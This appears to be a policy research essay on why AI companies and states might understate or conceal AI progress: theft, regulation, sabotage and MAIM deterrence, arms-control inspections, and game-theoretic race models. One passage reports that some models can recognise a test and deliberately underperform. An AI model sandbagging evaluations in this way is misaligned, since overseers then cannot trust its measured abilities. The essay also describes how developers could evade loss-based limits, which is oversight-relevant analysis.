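| Lobbying for a rule that hits only the leader | Costs rise | Unchanged | Yes, if a rival does it to win |
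| Regulation by a government | Costs rise | None | No, but the leader bears similar costs |

The leading AI developer may want to avoid the attention of government regulators, even though they are not its competitors. How strong this motive is depends on which companies a rule covers. In Harbring and colleagues' model, the strongest contestant's chance of winning stays the same if everyone's costs rise by the same proportion, but falls if only its own cost rises. The leader therefore has much less reason to look weak under a rule that covers all large developers than under one whose threshold is just above its rivals' level.

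Copying and sabotage also call for different kinds of secrecy. A company that fears distillation gains little by calling its model mediocre, since copiers can buy access and test it. Restricting access or hiding the parts of the output most useful for training a copy is more effective, and the company can still advertise its results. Weight theft is different because thieves can take a model that nobody outside the company has used. Announcing that such a model is far ahead would let them know it is worth stealing.

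### Reasons to look weaker and reasons to look stronger

Theft is therefore one motive for understatement, and regulation is another. Two AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. A developer near that threshold could save money by appearing to be below it. Political attention could also give developers a reason to understate their progress. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Under his proposal, the most advanced company would reach each limit first.

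The motives to look strong are at least as obvious. Recursive, a start-up that works on self-improving AI, recently raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to 商傳媒. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and has to persuade its shareholders that the money is well spent. Customers look for the best model they can afford. Some of Axios's sources blamed burnout at Google DeepMind on the feeling of being one step behind competitors, so a company that pretended to be behind might lose staff.

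A defence ministry presumably wants the strongest supplier, which gives developers a reason to impress it. But military work can alienate their staff. Other sources told Axios that Google's military deal had itself hurt morale, and the researcher Alex Turner resigned over the company's military contracts.

Companies may also compete to look careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became much more interested in the practice once candidates gave it as a reason for turning them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Even if they do, a company can gain by publicising its restraint, whether or not it fears attack.

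Securities law restricts false claims more than it restricts silence. In the United States, a company with publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet, may not mislead investors about facts that matter to them, whether by boasting or by understatement. The Supreme Court considered a case of understatement in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), in which shareholders said they had sold too cheaply because their company had denied being in merger talks. But in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Court held that silence does not violate the part of the main anti-fraud rule at issue unless it makes another statement misleading. A company with a strong unreleased model therefore takes less legal risk by keeping quiet than by denying that it has one.

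These incentives would likely lead companies to publicize their products but disclose little about their methods and unreleased work. Most companies with trade secrets behave this way, so the pattern alone is weak evidence about sabotage.

### Hidden reasoning and unreleased models

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it chose not to show users this reasoning in full. It cited competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning. In 2025 Google replaced the full reasoning shown by its Gemini 2.5 models with summaries, and Anthropic began to summarise longer passages of reasoning from its Claude 4 models.

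Traces are valuable to a copier because they show how a model reaches its answers. Hiding them protects that method but conceals very little about the model's ability, since anyone can still test the answers and all three companies kept publishing test scores. Fear of copying therefore explains the practice much better than fear of sabotage does.

Developers can conceal more about models they haven't released. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, contains data that AI companies rarely share and includes results for three models that Anthropic had used only internally. The scores below come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

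| Model | Status in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Internal | 175.8 |
| Anthropic, September | Internal | 181.8 |
| Anthropic, November | Internal | 186.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Released | 179.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Released | 176.4 |

The September model was stronger than the best Claude model that customers could buy in December. The November model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, a bigger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Comparing only released models would have put Anthropic 3 points ahead of OpenAI, but Anthropic's best model was almost 10 points ahead of OpenAI's best released model.

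That does not show that Anthropic leads by 10 points, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, and Anthropic does not know how it would score. Each company can see its own hidden progress but not its rival's, so their situation is closer to the contests with private information than to Münster's model.

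A company may keep a model internal for ordinary reasons, such as unfinished training, the need for more safety testing, or the cost of running it for millions of customers. In theory, it might also do so to get too far ahead for rivals to catch up. That works only if rivals cannot respond until it has succeeded, and a company that uses each unreleased model to help build the next gives them little to respond to. This motive is possible but undocumented, and Anthropic's decision to publish the scores counts against the idea that it wanted to look weak.

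Anthropic has also openly slowed down, at least for a time. In late November 2026 it delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and turned to alignment research and the security of its model weights. But it gave the danger of uncontrolled self-improvement as its reason, and it announced the delay publicly, so rivals could see it. Better security does guard against theft, though a company could improve it without stopping work on a model.

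Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees, saying Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Even if Amodei is right, giving up a lead on principle is not holding back as the theory defines it, because a company with such principles would do the same if its rivals were harmless.

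### Google's two accounts of its progress

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview with the *Financial Times*. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

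A company's modest safety report and confident interview can both be accurate, although a company that wanted to reassure regulators and impress investors might well produce the same pair. Suppose a company's models improved by 10 points last year through human work alone. This year the easy ideas have run out, so human work adds 6 points and AI assistance adds 4. The company could truthfully report that the pace of progress has not changed and tell an interviewer that AI is a major factor in the gains.

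The figures on computer code can be read the same way. According to The News International, the report shows that AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If writing code takes a quarter of a research project's time and AI triples the speed of that part, the whole project speeds up by only 20%.

The two statements may also have been about different things. The report's finding concerned the pace of research from end to end, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps researchers design models, tune them and generate training data. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own. The report also came out earlier, with Argon, the first of the Gemini 4 models, and Google released three more before the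 interview.

A faster run of releases does not prove faster research. Kavukcuoglu took over the development of Gemini in a reorganisation in August, which may have changed how quickly finished work reached customers. The news site Decrypt reported in October that Google credited Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. The length of the run also depends on where the count starts. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and Google released it on 13 October, so the four models took seven weeks counting from the announcement or five counting from the release. Google was showing its strength when it announced the model two weeks early.

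The October finding would count as understatement only if it was false when Google published it, and the November interview does not establish that.

### How much computing power Claude needed

Kaplan's post also corrected outsiders, who had generally overestimated the computing power used to train Anthropic's models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer.

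In the terms of contest theory, the outsiders had underestimated Anthropic's ability, although they seemed at first to have overestimated its strength. A company that gets the same model from less computing power has greater ability. Rivals could see how good Anthropic's models were, because its results were public, but not how efficiently it had made them.

Companies commonly keep their production methods private, so silence about computing power need not be a strategy. A company trying to escape regulation would have little reason to make this disclosure, which reveals that strong models can fall below the legal threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also urged lawmakers to lower that threshold to 10²⁵. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that such laws rest largely on the assumption that more capable models come from bigger training runs.

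The disclosure also omits a lot. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov observed that "most" models could exclude the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable. The post itself raises the wider problem that some proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring large computing clusters and would miss a developer who can build a dangerous model on a small one.

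### Measures that are cheap to understate

Pachocki's proposal relies partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan objects that this loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it learns through rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's own models gained abilities in this second stage that their pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

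| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. A company could therefore report its loss truthfully and still lead outsiders to underestimate its model. Comparing companies is even harder because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

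A developer could also easily make its loss worse on purpose by changing how the first stage of training ends, adding a second training objective, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to harm the finished product. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a developer would give up almost nothing by evading a limit this way, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Kaplan does not accuse anyone of having done this, but the concern is that a binding limit would create the motive.

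A capability score is harder to understate. The company must either make its product worse, which loses customers, or misreport the result, which auditors may discover. A display of strength can be credible for the same reason in Denter and colleagues' model, where weak newcomers would lose more than they gained by imitating it. But the risk of losing customers hardly applies to an internal model. Customers cannot compare the model with its reported score, so detecting an understatement depends on staff and auditors.

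Kaplan and Pachocki each work for a company that a shared limit would bind, and each may prefer a measure that suits their employer. But the figures in the table would be a problem for a limit based on loss no matter who pointed them out.

### What outsiders can check

Outside testing makes it hard for developers to understate what a released model can do, but it becomes less effective as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they concluded that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Stanford HAI also finds that companies are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. These discrepancies could reflect exaggeration as easily as understatement.

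Companies sometimes give safety as the reason for secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records that Google declined to name its main sources of new human-written training data "for safety and security reasons". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety is the real reason, because withholding this information also protects trade secrets.

A developer may understate a model's ability without meaning to, because some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. Google's report on Argon has a section on this possibility.

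Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, METR and Epoch AI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, but scores on Anthropic's internal index are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones because most of the tests behind Anthropic's index are private. Commenters on a Redwood Research blog post have asked Anthropic for better estimates of how much AI speeds up its research.

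Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. In October 2026 it announced that it could not veto reports by the METR staff it had let in, but could require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

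Disclosure rules add some pressure against understating progress. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their work, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The largest developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Because these duties cover risk rather than every measure of progress, a company could comply with them and still keep its lead secret from rivals.

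Confidential testing lets evaluators and officials learn how strong an unreleased model is without the company telling its competitors. This helps a leading company that fears theft or sabotage, and it removes one excuse for misleading the government. It works only if the evaluators see the company's strongest model and what they learn does not leak.

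## Whether leading states have reason to hide or slow their AI progress

A government that learns how strong a company's unreleased model is must decide how much to reveal to other governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicted that rivals would sabotage the AI projects of any state that came close to dominating the technology. It called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

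### The case for mutual sabotage

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. The prize is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rivals can see a leader's progress because security at most AI laboratories is lax. They can disrupt it because the strongest models depend on huge data centres and a fragile chip supply chain. They would rather disrupt it than lose, because a state that alone had superintelligence might overcome even nuclear deterrence.

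The most likely trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. A state that began one with a small lead might soon be too far ahead to catch, so its rivals would have to act before then. This resembles Gürtler and Münster's two-round game, in which a player one step ahead loses the prize to sabotage but a player three steps ahead is safe.

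The threat of sabotage alone may be enough to make a leading state hold back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how countries that fear sabotage might police themselves and avoid provocative projects. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and later operations against the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. None of the three shows a follower attacking a stronger state in peacetime, because the Allies feared they were behind Germany but were already at war with it, and the United States was much stronger than Iran and North Korea.

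In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the follower. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three steps is about 25%. The chance of the first two is 42%, which is more relevant to a leader worried about attack.

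These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a leader might reason. Delaney adds that if the United States expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. Only the second option would let a state keep making progress.

### Whether rivals could see the danger

A rival that wants to stop a leader in time must first recognise the danger. In his AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could do this reliably. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a better algorithm may matter more, and progress may come in bursts across many laboratories. Arnold gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025. DeepSeek had not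 hidden R1 and had even published its weights, so the surprise shows how easily a government can misjudge a rival that isn't trying to deceive it.

False alarms could be as dangerous as missed warnings. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance that a rival is close to dominance. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the rival was close, and 10% of the time if it was not. About seven in ten alarms would then be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a state that posed no immediate threat.

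Arnold also argues that China might spread false information to make itself look less advanced, and that this would be rational because it would help prevent sabotage. But the deception could backfire. If American officials discovered it, they might take it as evidence of a secret bid for dominance, and if they expected it, modest claims would not reassure them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposals. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. But a leader may never take a step alarming enough to provoke a response. Delaney points out that the United States could avoid attack without hiding anything, by expanding its computing power and training runs so gradually that China never saw a clear moment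 to intervene.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, partly because it may not be known who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the victim does not need to identify the attacker, because the risk of losing the project deters the leader no matter who would cause the loss. This is a good reply with regard to the leader's decision to race, but it fits poorly with their argument that small early attacks would signal to the leader that it had crossed a line. The leader would miss that signal if it mistook an attack for an accident or blamed a third country.

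Anonymity also makes sabotage harder to prevent. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller notes that threats of retaliation have little effect on an attacker who expects to stay hidden. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

### When a leader would stop, hide or hurry

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object to the original proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try to win, even if an attack would succeed.

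Suppose a leading state values winning at 100, staying level with its rivals at 50, and having its project sabotaged at 30. Its chance of winning before its rivals stop it is 20% if it races openly and 40% if it races secretly. The first row below gives its expected payoffs, and the other rows change one or two assumptions.

| Assumptions | Race openly | Race secretly | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
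| As above | 44 | 58 | 50 |
| Secrecy raises the chance of winning only to 25% | 44 | 47.5 | 50 |
| Sabotage leaves the state no worse off than stopping | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Either kind of race succeeds 90% of the time | 93 | 93 | 50 |
| As in the second row, but rivals have a 50% chance of sabotaging a state that holds back | 44 | 47.5 | 40 |

Deterrence works as its supporters hope only in the second row, where the leader does best to hold back. In the first row, secrecy is effective enough to make racing ahead in secret worthwhile. The third row represents the objection by Rehman and colleagues. In the fourth, the leader has nothing to fear and so no reason to hide. In the last row, holding back becomes the worst choice because rivals can't tell whether the leader has done so.

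In Ishida's model, able contestants hide their ability until the final period. The dash is a bolder strategy because the state also uses that time to get beyond reach. A state could instead act like Ishida's contestants, keeping an existing lead secret while working at an ordinary pace. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two strategies apart until one state suddenly pulled ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection in the third row by arguing that the threat would constrain even a determined leader. The leader would have to protect its projects with money that could have gone into research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a further assumption, that there is some level of progress outsiders can detect and halt, and that halting it would prevent smarter-than-human AI. If the leader could resume within weeks, or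 somewhere else, an attack would bring only a short delay.

If AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage, rivals could stop them only by threatening open military attack, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards as dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends that the United States deter attack by making its AI industry more resilient, without slowing down.

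Which advice is better depends largely on how much a rival fears losing. A rival that believes its survival is at stake may turn to war if the leading state protects itself against covert sabotage, while one that expects only a commercial or military disadvantage may accept that an attack isn't worth attempting. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the fear of conquest is exaggerated because artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most tasks, would not let a state safely invade a nuclear power whose forces were properly prepared. Mueller agrees with the critics of MAIM on several points but stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a rival might attack because it feared a weapon that no AI could build.

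### Whether a leader can make itself less frightening

A strong state could try to persuade rivals that it would not use its strength against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this. They call using AI to threaten another country's survival "trampling", and they ask how American leaders could commit in advance not to do it.

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States gained overwhelming power and abused it, but could prevent this for certain by attacking, at a loss of 20. It will attack only if it thinks the chance of such abuse is above 20%. If it is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power, it will hold off only if it thinks the chance that the United States would abuse that power is below 20%. But if it sees only a 50% chance that AI can confer such power and, if AI can, a 60% chance that the United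 States will get it first, it will hold off as long as it puts the chance of abuse below 67%. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to demonstrate to a rival that is certain of American dominance, but more feasible when rivals have realistic doubts.

Promises of restraint are hard to make credible for two reasons. A penalty that would deter the United States from breaking its word today might seem trivial once it had overwhelming power, so a US government with hostile aims could promise restraint and wait. Intentions may also change, because leaders leave office and power may change what they want. So even a state that truthfully says its aims are peaceful may fail to reassure anyone.

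Mueller offers a less demanding measure, which is for the leading state to avoid overselling AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. In the example, this would lower the rival's estimate of a 50% chance that overwhelming power is possible. The state would be modest about the technology rather than about its own progress. Mueller doubts that the American government could do much to moderate expectations, because companies and individuals with reasons to encourage investment have much more influence.

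Vagueness is risky too. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies in effect that speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

### Concealed power and preventive war

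The fear behind MAIM is an old one in international relations, where a state may fight a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Secrecy can protect a rising state from such an attack. The best-known advice of this kind came from Deng Xiaoping, who around 1990 urged China to keep a low profile, in words that English speakers usually translate as "hide your strength and bide your time". China was then far weaker than the United States and had time to grow if it did not alarm anyone.

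The advice therefore suits a follower whose growth could provoke a stronger state more than it suits an established leader, whose lead everyone already knows about. China does not seem to be following it in AI. Its government has declared a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Arnold notes that Chinese companies increasingly release models that anyone can download and inspect.

Theorists disagree about how far secrecy causes preventive war. Patell and Guest cite Robert Powell's work showing that a shift in power can lead to war even when both states are fully informed, because the rising state can't commit to not exploiting its future strength. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report Debs and Monteiro's result that states arm, or fight to prevent arming, only when one can't observe the other's decision to arm. If everyone could see that decision, a threat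 of certain punishment would deter it.

The two results differ partly because power shifts for different reasons in each. A government can decide not to build a weapon, but it may not be able to stop its economy from growing. AI progress has features of both. A state can cancel a secret military project, and its rivals can threaten it if it doesn't, but much of its AI progress comes from companies that would continue for commercial reasons. Making a military project visible could therefore remove secrecy as a cause of war, but commercial progress would remain a cause.

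### The openness that exposes a state

Inspections are the obvious way for a state to prove restraint, but states often refuse them. Coe and Vaynman explain why with a model in which one state can arm in secret and the other can watch for it. Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they may also show the inspecting state how to fight the other more effectively. A deal must give the inspector enough information to be confident of compliance, but not so much that it would rather attack.

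Suppose the issues in dispute are worth 100 in total. A war now would leave the inspecting state with 70 and the second state with 20, and would destroy the remaining 10. Each attempt by the second state to arm in secret lowers its payoff by 1 and has a 10% chance of success. Success would raise its war payoff from 20 to 80.

A deal would save the 10 that war destroys, and the inspecting state can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. An attempt to arm is worth about 5 to the second state, which is a 10% chance of gaining 60, minus the cost. But it loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the inspecting state detects it. If *d* is the chance of detecting a failed attempt, the second state complies when

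10 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*) ≥ 5

The chance of detection must therefore be at least 44%. If spies and satellites can reach that level, no inspections are necessary, but if they detect only 30% of attempts, the second state would have to let inspectors in.

The deal must also give the inspecting state at least as much as it could expect from attacking with the information its inspectors gather. The second state could expect about 25 from expelling the inspectors and arming, so at most 75 remains for the inspecting state. If the information would raise the inspecting state's war payoff from 70 to 74, a deal is still possible, provided the inspectors detect enough violations. If it would raise that payoff to 78, the inspecting state would rather attack than keep any deal the other would accept, so no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one than with a war.

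Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials took the lack of direct evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at concealment, and the United States invaded in 2003. A state with no active weapons programme can therefore obstruct inspectors to protect itself and still be attacked.

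Between the world wars, states managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. AI data centres are also large and hard to disguise, but counting them does not reveal how efficiently a laboratory uses them, as Anthropic's disclosures about its training showed. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study technologies with both civilian and military uses, and in a later essay they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems look alike and often run in the same places, so an inspector would need deep access, which could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses.

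One proposal is for leading states and companies to agree to make military AI systems recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware. Inspectors could then check a narrower set of systems. But the agreement would not directly address a rival's fear that a civilian laboratory was about to start an intelligence recursion.

### What formal models of the race predict

The earliest models of an AI race leave out sabotage and are mainly about how much safety competitors will sacrifice for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that foundational work by Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can increase the risk of catastrophe, because competitors then spend less on safety.

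*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares three cases: no state knows how capable any of the competitors are, each state knows only its own capability, or every state knows the capabilities of all. In each case, a state can perform better by accepting less safety, but an accident harms every state. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

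Revealing capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. As in the earlier raffle example, states compete less when they discover a wide gap but have reason to compete harder when they discover they are close. A leader far ahead might calm the race by showing its lead if its rivals can respond only by changing their own effort. If they can also sabotage, they can use the same information to choose whom to attack.

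*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose to race or pause, and it allows winning to do a state more harm than good. For example, suppose superintelligence is worth 60 to the state that gets it first and −60 to the other, and developing it may cause a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by 200. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If both pause, each gets 0.

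If the chance of catastrophe is below about 23%, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so a state that agreed to pause would have an incentive to race in secret. Above 23%, a state still prefers to race if its rival races, but it prefers to pause if its rival pauses. It therefore gains by letting the rival see that it has paused. The incentive shifts from secrecy to openness even though neither state's ability has changed. The example assumes that the risk is the same whether one state races or both do.

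*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) centers on sabotage between the United States and China. In its basic game, the two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever its rival does, so both choose it. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI that neither can control.

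Root's game predicts that states will sabotage rivals both ahead of and behind them. This is closer to what has happened so far than the usual account from MAIM's supporters, in which the leading state is the target.

### A leader that restricts its follower

In the clearest case of one state impeding another's AI progress, the leader is impeding the follower. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It has loosened the rules at times, as in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

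Chip controls are sabotage in the economic sense, even though they are legal and the United States defends them on security grounds, because they raise a particular rival's costs. American chipmakers lose sales under them.

This is the opposite of the simple prediction that rivals pull down whoever is ahead. That prediction comes from contests with at least three participants, where each can choose whom to sabotage. In a contest between two, the side that is better at sabotage does more of it, which is why sabotage helped Ana when Carl was her only rival. If the same damage instead took her twice as much effort as it took him, each would win half the time, despite her greater ability at work.

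The United States has been better able to slow its rival through trade restrictions because it and its allies control much of the technology that goes into advanced chips. China has some leverage too. In October 2025 it announced export limits on rare earths that would have affected chipmakers, then suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce. China may have the advantage in covert operations, since Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones.

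A leader may also have reason to hold its follower back to delay the follower's use of a risky technology. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state often won't deploy such a technology before catching up, as long as the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. But a state that expects controls to leave it permanently behind may come to see the rivalry as more hostile.

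China may have had little wish to sabotage the United States. Mueller suggests that it could choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans do the expensive early work and then putting the results to better use. In Ishida's model, a weak contestant with a single rival attacks only when it gains more from attacking than from working. China has a third option, copying, but an attack that stopped American research would leave it with no new American ideas to copy.

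The reasoning about three contestants could apply again if other countries are involved. Delaney argues that Russia has more reason than China to disrupt American AI because Russia can't hope to compete. China would share the benefit of a Russian attack without bearing the risk. But no government is publicly known to have attacked another's laboratories to stop it from winning the AI race. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but during a conflict with the United States that had other causes.

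The American government has not acted as if it wanted to seem weaker than it is, either. It called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The title is weak evidence about secret projects, since a government could boast about its industry while hiding its most advanced work. But it suggests that officials wanted investment, allies and public support more than they feared provoking China.

Chip controls may do more to encourage concealment on the Chinese side. A company that reveals how many restricted chips it has, or where it uses them, helps American officials find gaps in the rules. It can hide this and still publish its models and test scores, as Chinese companies do. American officials would then know roughly how good the models were, but not how much computing power went into them or how much damage the controls had done.
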